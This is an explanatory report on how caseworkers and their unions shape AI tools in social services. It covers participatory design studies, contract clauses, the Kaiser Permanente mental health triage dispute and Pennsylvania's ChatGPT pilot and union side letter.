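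Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how an AI tool for each task should behave. Workers preferred tools that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative ones. The gap on tolerance was 1.27 points on a five-point scale in community and social service, compared with 1.07 in education and 0.76 in management. The difference matters when, for example, an applicant cleans for four households that pay her in cash. A strict form requires the caseworker to enter an employer before continuing, while a tolerant one accepts a note explaining the situation. Quality reviewers may still prefer the strict form because it stops staff leaving things out.

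The developers were mostly software, data and IT engineers from an online panel, so they may not think like the people who build casework tools. An agency can check this by asking its caseworkers and its vendor the same dozen questions before configuration starts, then discussing the questions where their answers differ most.

### What UK social workers asked for

An open interview lets workers raise problems that the researcher has not thought of, which they cannot do when rating a fixed list of tasks. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues held 13 such interviews in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Each lasted an hour and covered current problems, hopes and fears about AI, and how practitioners should take part in designing it.

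None of the 13 interviewees wanted algorithmic decision systems, meaning software that scores a case or recommends what to do about it. They objected that such systems miss what a social worker notices on walking into a house, and that people hate the thought of a machine making decisions about them. They wanted help with administration instead. Six asked for a better way to find local services, which was the most common request. One described trying to find a counsellor who worked with 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and took referrals from the right borough. Another had made a spreadsheet of services for the whole team, but had no time to keep it up to date.

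Wassall and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which 53 of 152 English local authorities used predictive tools. One interviewee suspected that tools for big decisions were unnecessary, because social workers already make those decisions jointly with managers, police and health staff. In this interviewee's view, the hard decisions were the small ones that a social worker makes alone every day. Social workers could not have raised this point in a survey that asked only how accurate a predictive risk model should be.

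The interviewees disagreed about transcription. Two welcomed it, one expecting it to save hours every week. Two others had strong reservations. One of them pointed out that families say useful things in casual conversation, and might say less if they knew software was recording every word. Dozens of councils have since adopted these tools and could now check whether this worry was justified, but they would have to ask families and listen to conversations, not just count the minutes saved.

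### A prototype and real case files

Interviews and ratings collect opinions about tools that many people have never used. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that went beyond collecting opinions. The researchers, most of them at the National University of Singapore, began in late 2023 with two 90-minute workshops for 27 staff of a family service agency and a youth agency. They showed the staff what ChatGPT did well and badly, then split them into tables of four to six. Staff wrote sticky notes about their day, their recent difficulties and how AI might help. They then grouped similar notes on a board, quickly sketched possible tools, and finally raised their worries.

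Paperwork was a major complaint, especially rewriting the same information for different readers. Staff also found it hard to get a full picture of a case from many pages of notes, and feared missing warning signs that showed only when the notes were considered together. The researchers built a simple prototype to address these complaints. A worker pasted in her notes and chose what OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo would write from them: a standard report, a list of the client's risks or strengths, or a proposed plan based on a particular kind of therapy.

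In May 2024, 24 other practitioners from the family agency tried the prototype in eight small groups, using anonymised files from recent clients. Several said its reports were good enough to copy and paste. Its assessments were less reliable. When one worker entered a case of family conflict, the output left out the most serious risk, and the worker asked, "Where is the violence?" For another client, the tool suggested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment, but the worker judged that the client lacked the intellectual capacity for it.

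Workshop participants had already worried about inaccurate output, but that worry was too general for a developer to act on. The trial produced a specific requirement, that an assessment of family conflict must mention violence. It also revealed a use that had not been among the workshops' main ideas. Junior staff could bring the tool's suggestions to supervision, and supervisors could use it to find questions to ask. One junior worker liked being able to move a case forward without consulting a supervisor, which was close to what some senior staff feared. A senior worker thought that bad recommendations would soon become obvious in practice, though by then the client would already have experienced their effects.

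Newer staff valued the tool most where they had the least training. One worker who had never attended formal CBT training said the output gave some idea of where to start, but that worker would also find it hard to tell whether the plan was any good. If a pilot asked only how helpful people found the tool, the highest ratings would go to the uses where review catches the fewest errors. A better test would be to have an experienced colleague check the plans that new staff approved.

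Each session lasted under an hour, and there was no follow-up. The study does not show whether workers would still check the reports after six months, or whether a second version mentioned the violence.

### Tracking progress in Toronto

A child welfare agency in Toronto was concerned that some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary, and wanted to know whether AI could help by reading its case notes. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. Two of the agency's staff were co-authors. Each family normally gets a service plan about a month after its case moves to ongoing support. The plan sets activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. Caseworkers then write a note about every visit, call and email. The researchers had 52,748 of these notes, on 720 families.

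The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model released by Meta in 2024, because they could run it without sending private records to an outside company. The model summarised each note and then gave a yes or no answer on whether it showed the family working on a planned activity. For 100 cases, a researcher also read all 6,031 notes and gave her own answers, consulting the agency's staff about unclear ones. The last two columns below show how often the model's answer was yes when hers was no, and the reverse. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

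| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model did best on short, fairly routine cases and worse on longer ones. Some of its mistakes came from missing knowledge. It did not link "Form 1", which Ontario doctors use to send someone for psychiatric assessment, to mental health. It also counted any mention of support as progress towards a plan to build a "support system". Today's much stronger models would probably avoid many of these errors.

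Other disagreements would remain with any model, because people disagreed too. One plan called for the agency to help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the parents were so hostile that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. Managers might not count this as progress because mediation was not her job, but caseworkers often work outside their official duties to build trust with a family, and by that standard it would count. Someone has to decide what counts as progress before software can track it. If managers decide alone, a caseworker who has spent a week keeping two parents talking may appear to have done nothing.

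The longest cases raised a similar problem. Fewer of the notes concerned the plan as these cases went on, because new troubles had made it outdated. For example, a father under house arrest could not make the visits that the plan called for. A manager might think a caseworker is neglecting a plan that the caseworker considers out of date. The agency's staff suggested that software might detect when notes depart from the plan and prompt workers to revisit the goals. The same output could help a caseworker ask for an early review or help a manager discipline her, so workers would want to know who receives it.

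Moon and colleagues write that caseworkers would want the most support with complex cases. They base this on their work with the agency; the study analysed case notes and did not survey caseworkers. The claim is still plausible. The 25 longest cases in the sample had about 124 notes each, or some 30,000 words per case for a new caseworker to read. She might welcome a summary even if she would not trust the model's assessment of progress. A workshop could have established which of the two she wanted before anyone built a tool.

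### Whether caseworkers can speak for clients

Caseworkers see what clients go through, and agencies find them easier to invite to a meeting than clients. But a caseworker who is asked to represent a family also has power over it. Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people who had worked in US child welfare or experienced it, including 14 parents. Two workshops were for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run them. The researchers explained how predictive risk models work, led an hour-long discussion, then asked each person for at least four ideas for changing the models or the system. They also asked whether agencies should use the models at all, which most such projects do not.

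Parents and staff agreed on many points. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Both groups said that agencies punished families more than they supported them. One caseworker complained that foster parents received plenty of money and help, while the agency blamed the original parents for lacking both. Some of this agreement may come from the choice of participants, since at least four of the agency staff had been investigated and many of the parents worked as advocates for other parents.

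But staff and parents disliked the models for different reasons. Staff worried that if they disagreed with a high score and a child died, the score would be held against them. Parents worried about surveillance and about having more to fight. One mother, whose child the agency had placed in foster care, said parents already fought the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". A design that recorded caseworkers' reasons for departing from a score could protect them from blame without helping parents.

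Interests conflicted most clearly over what the data should measure. Participants suggested using it to evaluate agencies, caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families, instead of the families themselves. Someone from a private agency argued that a family's six past cases were six occasions on which the agency had failed to help. Some staff supported the idea. Parents have an obvious interest in such software, but a workshop of caseworkers would be unlikely to propose software that monitors caseworkers, and a union might well oppose it.

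People also disagreed about wording. One administrator thought families might be more comfortable if "high risk" were changed to "high need". A parent replied, in effect, that any label would make people hide their struggles instead of asking for help. An agency that consulted only its staff might have changed the label and considered the problem solved.

Many of the suggestions needed little technology or none:

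- Hire and train caseworkers better, improve their working conditions, and make more decisions as a team.
- Give money directly to families instead of spending it on the agency or its models.
- Change the laws and policies that harm families.
- Possibly use checklists and established practice guides instead of predictive models.
- Abolish the child welfare system.

Caseworkers and clients could both gain from the first of these. The second would move money away from the agency that employs the caseworkers, and the last, abolition, would end their jobs. Abolition also leaves open who would step in when a child is in danger, which is the strongest reason many professionals would give for rejecting it. Neither caseworkers nor clients can fully speak for that child, since a parent may want less monitoring in a home where the child needs somebody to notice the danger. The researchers excluded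 people under 18 and recruited few who had grown up in foster care.

Caseworkers can tell a designer a lot about clients' practical problems, such as which letters confuse them and which documents they struggle to find. They represent clients much less well when a tool would record clients, score them or change the balance of power between clients and caseworkers. An agency needs to hear from clients directly about such tools, at least sometimes without staff in the room. Parents are unlikely to criticise caseworkers freely in front of someone who could recommend taking their children away.

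### Where the method breaks down

A workshop can be open and friendly without giving workers a say in the main decision. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks AI will take on, and workers then help with the details. In Toronto, the agency chose the question. In the Singapore project, both agencies had already expressed interest in generative AI, and staff heard about ChatGPT before they described their difficulties, so it is not surprising that they sketched AI tools. Stapleton and colleagues also explained the technology first, but they began their questions by asking what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, without mentioning the models. Participants suggested giving money directly to families and training staff better, as well as new uses for data.

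Managers can fairly object that a director who has to choose a transcription tool by March cannot do much with a proposal to abolish the agency. Unlimited scope can also leave everyone disappointed. One of the UK interviewees recalled a project in which each group had silently hoped for something different and nobody got it. The agency can address both problems by saying at the start which decisions are still open. The options should include "none of these tools", and workers should be told the price of each tool so that they can compare it with the cost of an extra administrator.

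The people who take part are seldom typical. For the UK interviews, the head of policy and research at the British Association of Social Workers approached 16 people, nine of whom agreed, and four more answered an advertisement. Only five of the 13 were frontline workers. Their unanimous support for involving practitioners is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who doubt the value of being consulted tend not to volunteer for a study about it. The busiest caseworkers are probably missing too; one interviewee said colleagues did not have the headspace.

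Interviewees suggested paying people for their time and training a few interested colleagues to speak for the rest. Payment helps, but training representatives may work less well, because someone who spends months with developers gradually stops seeing the tool as her colleagues do. An agency could instead pick staff at random from each team and give them time during working hours to take part, with cover for their cases. It should also have senior and junior staff meet separately for part of the time. The Singapore workshops included directors, and most of the trial groups mixed supervisors with more junior staff, who may not have wanted to admit in front of their supervisors how much they would copy without checking.

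Workers may want different things from a tool once they have used it. A worker who rejects transcription in an interview may love it by the second week and be tired of correcting it by the tenth. The Singapore trial produced ideas and complaints that the workshops had not, but different people took part in it, so using the tool may not be the only reason. An agency can get better evidence by asking the same staff the same questions before the pilot, after one month and after six months. This will still miss effects that take years to appear, such as new recruits never learning to write an assessment, so the agency also has to keep checking after rollout and be able to end the contract.

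The hardest problem is that nobody has to act on the findings. One UK interviewee who had been consulted about a system said that "not much of it made it into the final product". Another described people who gave their time as experts, saw nothing change and concluded that they had been there as a token. In the US workshops, a parent asked the lead researcher whether the work would help families or just his career. Moon and colleagues make the same criticism of their own field, saying that short workshops are often "extractive" because researchers get a publication and agencies carry on as before.

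Their remedy is a long partnership in which the agency and its staff choose the questions. Someone is then more likely to use the results, but the agency's managers may end up choosing which ones. None of these six studies documents an agency revising or dropping a tool because of what its workers said. Agencies do drop tools for other reasons. Hackney Council in London stopped using a commercial prediction system after public criticism and said that it had not delivered the expected benefits, according to Wassall and colleagues. Stapleton and colleagues describe how parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

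An agency that wants its staff to take a workshop seriously can promise beforehand to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date and to give reasons for each refusal. This takes little effort and gives workers a written record they can cite later. Managers can still refuse every recommendation unless a joint committee or another body can require them to negotiate.

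## What union contracts can secure

A union contract can require managers to tell staff about a new tool before buying it, whereas a workshop can only recommend that they do. Managers and the union usually renegotiate the contract every few years, and in between the union can ask an outside arbitrator to enforce it.

### From questions to a strike

Talks normally begin with questions, because a union needs to know what a tool does before it can write sensible rules for it. In *Intro to Bargaining Over AI*, a set of training slides from the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), Ho suggests asking what employee data the system will collect, what studies have found about its accuracy, how staff can override it, and which new functions the vendor expects to add. A tool that starts out drafting case notes might later score them. US employers must answer information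 requests that are relevant to bargaining. They can withhold genuine trade secrets, but must then look for another way to inform the union, such as letting one expert read the documents in confidence.

The union then proposes wording and the employer makes a counter-offer. If they can't agree, a mediator can help them talk but can't impose terms. After that, private-sector workers in the US can strike, and the employer can impose its final offer if the talks are genuinely deadlocked. Where the law bans strikes, an arbitration board may write the disputed terms instead.

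Some employers won't discuss AI at all. They refuse because "no one knows what it is yet, and it's moving too fast", according to Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the British Columbia Federation of Labour's AI committee, in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026). She counters that film workers in the province have had AI protections in their contracts for years. The employers have a point about detailed rules, which can go out of date before the contract expires, but an agency can promise notice of new tools without knowing what they will be.

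### Decisions and their effects

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) covers most private employers in the US, including non-profits. It requires them to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but leaves some business decisions to management. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over that decision, only over its effects on the cleaners. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the court had required a manufacturer to bargain over its decision to replace its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, because the replacements did the same work in the same plant.

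Software that takes over casework falls between the two. The service continues and only how it is provided changes, which helps the union's argument. The employer can reply that it is making a large investment and reorganising the service, which are normally management decisions.

If a non-profit counselling agency buys software to screen new clients, and the law treats the purchase as management's decision, the union can still bargain over layoffs, retraining, caseloads and what happens to a counsellor who disagrees with the software. It can propose a different tool or no tool, but it can't lawfully strike over that proposal. Bargaining over these effects also tends to start after the agency has chosen a product, when workers have lost their best chance to influence the choice.

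The NLRA does not cover state and local governments, which employ most eligibility workers and child protection investigators. Each state sets its own rules:

- Pennsylvania's law lists "utilization of technology" among the matters on which public employers need not bargain, though they must discuss its impact if the union asks. Pennsylvania nevertheless has a side letter on AI, a binding supplement to a union contract.
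- New York requires bargaining over working conditions but bans public employees from striking. Those who strike anyway lose two days' pay for each day out.
- California lets most public employees strike.
- North Carolina, where county offices run SNAP, treats any contract between a union and a public body as void.

### What each clause controls

The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) argues in its bargaining guide that no single "AI clause" can protect workers, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). CUPE tells its local branches to review the whole agreement and add protections over several rounds of talks. Much depends on how the contract defines AI, and Ho's list of priorities starts with a "broad definition". If a contract covers only generative AI, an agency can buy a predictive risk model without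 breaking it.

In the US and Canada, a union enforces a clause by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that goes to an arbitrator if managers won't settle it. This can take months, and staff normally have to keep using the tool in the meantime. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says so in writing, so a British union often has to rely on negotiation or industrial action.

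Notice clauses set when an employer must tell workers about a new tool. AFSCME wants "ample notice and transparency", with the union "consulted and engaged through procurement process". An arbitrator can easily check whether a notice went out on time, but might only order the employer to hold the meeting it missed. If a clause requires only notice and a meeting before rollout, an employer could sign a three-year deal with a vendor, then comply by giving the union 30 days' notice and meeting once. Notice before the employer invites bids is therefore more useful to workers than longer notice after it has bought a tool.

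Disclosure clauses set out what the employer must reveal. CUPE's proposal would let a worker demand a full explanation of any decision an AI system made about her. The union can file a grievance if the employer gives no answer, but it may struggle to prove that an answer is incomplete. The employer could hand over the vendor's brochure, or say truthfully that the vendor has told it nothing more. A safer clause names the documents required, such as error tests, current settings and a list of the data collected, and requires the employer to obtain them when it buys the tool.

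Human review clauses reserve some decisions for people. CUPE seeks a guarantee that employees will not be subject to decisions made entirely by AI. This would protect a caseworker from an automated dismissal, but clients need separate wording to protect them from an automated refusal. System logs can show an arbitrator that a caseworker approved each case, but they are poor evidence that she read it, and an employer could comply while giving her only two minutes per case. A minimum review time or a caseload limit would do more for quality. Managers can reasonably object that a fixed minimum of, for example, ten minutes will become wasteful as the tool improves, so the clause could let both sides shorten it if sample checks show fewer errors.

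Clauses on replacement vary most in strength. AFSCME's wording would "prohibit AI from replacing workers or eroding bargaining unit work". Under the ban on replacement, an arbitrator can easily identify a layoff, though the union still has to show that AI caused it. But Ho notes that public employers already use AI to avoid filling vacancies. An office with 100 eligibility workers that loses 12 a year and replaces none will have 76 after two years, without laying anyone off. The ban on eroding bargaining unit work covers this better, but it also makes disputes likely over every task the software affects. A required minimum number of posts is easier to enforce, but an agency with a shrinking budget would find it much harder to accept.

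Retraining clauses cover workers whose tasks disappear. AFSCME asks for proper training and "opportunities for upskilling". A union can check attendance and paid hours, but an employer could satisfy loose wording with an hour-long video, or train people for jobs it has no plans to create. A guaranteed post at the same pay gives the worker more than a promise of training. AFSCME also wants "accretion of AI-related positions", meaning that new jobs, such as checking AI output, come under the union contract. Without that, an agency could cut ten unionised posts and create four non-union ones to supervise the software.

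Limits on monitoring restrict what an employer may do with the data a tool collects. AFSCME would prohibit using AI for "worker monitoring, surveillance, or evaluation", and CUPE would prohibit its use in discipline and dismissal. These clauses are relatively enforceable because the employer usually has to justify a dismissal to an arbitrator, who can disregard evidence that the contract bans. A manager could still read the software's figures privately and then watch the slowest worker in person. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026), call-centre nurses said that pressure over call length put patients at risk, though they couldn't be certain because they have no contact with patients after the call. A complete ban on evaluation could harm clients by preventing an agency from finding out who approves bad drafts. The agency could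 audit a sample of notes without the workers' names to learn how common the problem is, but it wouldn't learn whose notes need correcting.

Reopening clauses let either side demand new talks before the contract expires. They matter because a four-year contract signed when ChatGPT appeared would have run until November 2026. An arbitrator can order an employer to attend these talks but usually can't make it agree to anything. Many contracts also ban strikes during their term, which leaves the union with little leverage unless the reopening clause lifts the ban or sends a deadlock to arbitration.

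### The Ontario hospital award

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) sought a contract clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. Ontario bans hospital strikes, so a three-member arbitration board chaired by Colin Johnston set the terms of the new agreement, which covers about 14,000 allied and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals. The board rejected the clause on 17 August 2026 because it considered the existing contract article on technological change broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

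OPSEU's president, JP Hornick, has said the union fears job losses, the replacement of job functions and AI surveillance, and does not want employers to introduce AI without hearing from workers. These concerns are an argument for notice at the planning stage.

The Ontario Hospital Association represented the hospitals. Arbitration law favoured them, because Canadian boards generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed to on their own, and expect whichever side wants new language to show why the old language is inadequate. It is difficult for a union to show this before the technology has caused a dispute. There are also practical arguments against OPSEU's wording. A hospital might "anticipate" using dozens of products that it never buys, and ordinary office software can gain AI features through an update that no manager planned.

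If a hospital later denies that a new AI tool counts as technological change, OPSEU can still quote the board's reading of the article in the award. The ruling helps less with timing, because technological change articles often apply once an employer has decided on a change that will affect jobs. They may not cover a tool that changes work without cutting posts, such as a transcription tool that alters how a hospital social worker writes every assessment. AI was one of about 20 non-wage issues the union brought to the board this time. The agreement expires on 31 March 2027, so the union can try again soon, preferably with examples of tools that the existing article did not cover.

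### Mental health triage at Kaiser Permanente

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 psychologists, clinical social workers and other mental health staff in Northern California at Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit health insurer and care provider. Their contract expired in September 2025, and AI became one of the main disputes in the talks over a new one.

The dispute concerns triage, the first judgement about how urgently a patient needs help and what kind. In a complaint to regulators, NUHW (2026) says licensed therapists used to make this judgement in phone calls of 10 to 15 minutes. The union alleges that since January 2024, clerical staff have instead asked scripted questions, typically for less than three minutes, and an algorithm has determined the next step. Patients with anxiety or depression can also fill in an online "e-visit" questionnaire.

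Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician, said in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) that the new system had missed self-harm and a past suicide attempt. NUHW helps fund Capital & Main, which published the article, but her account is still serious evidence that the system can fail. It can't show how often, because the patients who end up talking to her are the upset and badly routed ones. Therapists presumably missed some warning signs under the old system too.

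Kaiser did not attend a July 2026 San Francisco hearing on the dispute but sent written answers, which appear in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026) and CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

| Issue | What the union and its members allege | What Kaiser answers | What regulators have done |
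|---|---|---|---|
| Phone triage | Clerical staff and an algorithm make clinical decisions, which breaks state law | Clerical staff make appointments and pass emergencies to clinicians | State investigation, no published finding by July 2026 |
| E-visit | Software recommends care within seconds, with no clinician checking | The tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions | State investigation, no published finding by July 2026 |
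| Access to care | Some high-risk patients have waited weeks | It now consistently meets state rules on timely care | Settlements in 2023 and 2026 over delayed or denied care |

Kaiser's settlements leave the dispute over triage unresolved. In 2023, Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine and spend $150 million on improvements after California found serious delays. In February 2026, it agreed with the US Department of Labor to pay a $2.8 million penalty and reimburse patients at least $28.3 million. The department said Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires to keep them from getting care, which sounds close to the union's complaint, but Kaiser says the case did not involve AI. California had also fined Kaiser over long waits in 2014, nearly a decade before the new system, so delays alone can't show that the software made things worse.

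The union has more specific evidence about the e-visit, reporting four occasions when patients completed the questionnaire and received a recommendation almost at once. Kaiser had written in December 2025 that a health professional reviews the answers and that patients hear back within four hours. Such quick recommendations are hard to reconcile with that description, but they are consistent with Kaiser's statement about AI, because a simple scoring rule could produce them. California law prohibits "artificial intelligence, algorithms, or other software tools" from supplanting a clinician's judgement, so using a scoring rule could still violate it. A contract clause that mentioned only AI might not cover the e-visit.

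The questionnaire also leaves out the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, one of nine in a standard depression test. Researchers often use the shorter version. On the opening page, Kaiser tells people with such thoughts to call a clinic instead, and every screen shows a phone number. This is reasonable for patients who read the page and admit how bad their symptoms are, but depressed people often play them down.

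Khalsa's triage team shrank from nine people to three in about three years. In KQED's *Northern California Kaiser Therapists Hold 1-Day Strike Over AI Patient Care Concerns* (2026), Kaiser said it had nearly doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had never laid off mental health clinicians in the region. Both could be true if therapists moved from triage to other work, which a ban on layoffs would not have prevented. Kaiser could fairly argue that patients benefit when therapists spend their time on therapy instead of phone calls, provided the new triage finds the people in danger.

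NUHW wants the contract to say that AI "is not to replace but to assist" employees. Kaiser has instead offered a joint AI committee, modelled on its AI agreement with another group of unions. The committee would "provide input and recommendations", as Sims and Smith (2026) told staff in *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation*. The union's sentence would be enforceable but vague, since each side could claim that the e-visit assists therapists. The committee could discuss the e-visit in detail, but Kaiser could ignore its advice. A clause reserving triage for licensed clinicians would address the complaint more directly than either proposal.

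Holding out costs the therapists money. Kaiser has offered raises totalling 17.5% over four years but won't backdate them. *NUHW bargaining next steps* (Sims and Smith, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience had missed out on up to $5,900 by not accepting earlier offers. The union held a one-day strike in March, and the two sides scheduled mediation for 11 to 14 August. The union has also used pressure from outside the talks. San Francisco's supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care, as Gokhale (2026) reported in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*. The resolution is not a contract term, but Kaiser would not want to lose the city and other local public employers as customers, since they paid it $508 million in premiums in 2025.

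### Vendors, legislatures and workers without a union

A contract binds the employer that signed it, which often isn't the organisation that runs the software. District Council 37 (DC 37), an AFSCME affiliate in New York City, represents staff who decide SNAP and Medicaid applications. Its executive director, Henry Garrido, testified to a state senate committee in January 2026 that the contractor Maximus had wrongly processed more than 30,000 cases with an AI program, and that DC 37's members had worked overtime to correct them. Rodriguez's *Making AI Work for Labor* describes Maximus as holding its contracts with the state. DC 37 can bargain with the city over that overtime, but it can't use a city contract to make a state contractor fix its software.

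Garrido also criticised a tool at the city's children's services agency, saying an audit had found that it used ten-year-old training data and factors that stood in for race and income. These are the union's claims, and Rodriguez's article in the union magazine includes no reply from the agency or Maximus. They do show why DC 37 took the problem to legislators and supported New York's LOADinG Act, which bars state agencies from using automated decision-making in public services unless a law authorises it. The act protects staff and also applicants, who can't file a grievance under a caseworker's contract when software wrongly refuses them.

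Employers can also move work to a vendor. Twelve nurses at Montefiore hospital in the Bronx, who checked that treatment was coded correctly for insurers, lost their jobs in July 2026 when the hospital gave the work to a contractor, Datavant. A strike earlier that year had won them AI protections. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), their union filed a grievance saying the hospital had announced the layoffs without first meeting it to discuss alternatives. The hospital called Datavant's software a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". For this reason, CUPE advises its branches to use bans on contracting out. Such a ban protects the work whether a person or a program takes it over, so the union doesn't have to prove what the vendor's software is.

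Legislatures can restrict or extend a union's influence. SNAP workers' contracts cannot cancel the federal penalties for high error rates that are pushing states towards AI, or make a state legislature pay for more staff. CUPE (2026) bargains for protections on AI and has also asked Canada's federal government to put protections into law.

Most American workers have no union contract. About a tenth belong to a union, and about a third of public employees do. Even a vote to unionise may not lead to talks. Mental health workers at a Wisconsin site of Rogers Behavioral Health, which uses an AI intake chatbot, voted 54 to 4 to join NUHW in April 2026. By August, Romeo reported, Rogers had not agreed to meet them. Rogers says that licensed clinicians make all its admission and treatment decisions, but staff told Romeo that patients were ending up in the wrong level of care. The staff wanted to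 know exactly how the company used the software.

*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Poydock and Sanders, November 2026), a brief the Economic Policy Institute produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and two other groups, proposes strengthening bargaining through bills like the PRO Act. That bill would fine employers for breaking labour law and send a first contract to mediation, then arbitration, if the two sides can't agree. It could help the Rogers workers get a contract, though it would leave open whether an employer has to bargain over the decision to automate. Because it amends the NLRA, it would not help state or county caseworkers. A separate bill, the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, would guarantee them a right to bargain, but Congress has not passed it.

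## Joint labour–management committees

A joint committee is a standing body of worker and management representatives. It can discuss a software change at its next meeting, which is useful because vendors can change their software overnight while the union contract covering it may have three years left to run. Kaiser Permanente offered its therapists a committee that could only make recommendations, instead of the contract wording they wanted. How much a committee achieves depends largely on practical details, such as who controls the software's settings and whether that person attends the meetings.

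### From a complaint to a new setting

Imagine a benefits office whose software checks documents as applicants upload them. An eligibility worker notices that it keeps rejecting handwritten notes from people who pay a cleaner in cash. The notes are valid evidence of income, so she tells applicants to bring them to the office instead. She could do this for years without the people who run the software hearing about it. A joint committee might deal with the problem like this:

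1. The worker adds it to a shared list, with the type of document and the date but no client's name.
2. Her union representative asks other offices about it. One rejected note may just be a bad photograph, but forty rejections across six offices suggest a fault in the software.
3. Before the meeting, managers give every member the same figures, including how many handwritten notes the software rejected and how many of those caseworkers later accepted.
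4. The committee recommends a change, such as letting applicants submit a handwritten note after a warning.
5. The person who controls the setting, perhaps the IT director, accepts or refuses by an agreed date and gives reasons.
6. The IT team tries the new setting on old documents, because a looser check may also let through pages that nobody can read.
7. The representative tells the worker what happened, and the shared list shows everyone else.

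A committee that sees only launch dates can help with little beyond training. It needs to see planned purchases to influence the choice of a tool, and error figures and current settings to fix one already in use. The fifth step is harder when the vendor charges for every change, or when a county office uses software that belongs to the state.

Some committees have very little power. A memorandum on AI from Harvard University (2026) reserves "sole discretion" over the technology to the university and lets the union raise concerns for discussion at an existing committee. Equal numbers of workers and managers don't solve this, because either side can block a recommendation but managers can still buy the tool without a recommendation. Workers get a real veto only if the contract requires the committee's approval before a purchase, and then someone has to break ties. Managers of public agencies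 have a serious argument against such a veto, because they answer to elected politicians when benefits go wrong and the union's representatives do not.

### The ChatGPT pilot in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's committee grew out of a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. Between March 2024 and March 2025, 175 employees of 14 state agencies used it in their daily work. The state's best-known finding is that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day.

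The average saving of 95 minutes a day comes from participants' own estimates in an exit survey, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). They also estimated that they used the tool for 35 minutes a day. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania's Workforce with Generative AI* (2025), an award application, specifies that both averages apply to the days on which people used ChatGPT. Nearly half the participants were occasional users. Someone who saved 95 minutes by using it one day a week would average 19 minutes saved per working day.

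The participants were volunteers, and 136 of them gave feedback through surveys every other week, weekly focus groups and some interviews. The state's researchers warned that this group did not represent the workforce, and that people who had given up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. The researchers relied on self-reports and did not time the same tasks with and without the tool. The 95-minute figure is therefore decent evidence that many people found ChatGPT useful, but a weak basis for estimating how many hours the state would gain by giving it to everyone.

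It is weaker still for casework. Writing made up 36% of reported uses and research 27%, and participants included lawyers, personnel staff and construction managers. *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that state policy bars employees from entering personal or confidential information into AI tools. An eligibility worker can ask for a clearer way to explain a rule, but she can't paste in a client's file and ask what is missing.

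### The side letter with Local 668

Steve Catanese, president of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) Local 668, saw the pilot as a possible threat to his members' jobs and asked the state for an agreement. The local represents nearly 10,000 state employees, many of them in social services and benefits offices. Pennsylvania law did not require the state to bargain over its use of technology, but the state agreed to talk, and the two sides reached a deal in March 2025.

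The Pennsylvania deal consists of a published letter from Governor Josh Shapiro, which makes eight commitments to state employees in general, and a binding side letter between his administration and a major union. *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI based on interviews with leaders on both sides, reports that the side letter formally created the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group. The side letter also defines a public employee as a person and promises that "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs".

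*Bargaining Victory* (Miller and Conti-Cook, 2025) lists further protections, including monitoring for discrimination and human involvement at every step instead of only at the end. Miller and Conti-Cook advised the union, so they had reason to present the deal favourably. They also point out that the agreement has no end date, which should help it stay in force after the governor who signed it leaves office. Catanese was more cautious and told the Inquirer that the protections were not "fully guaranteed forever".

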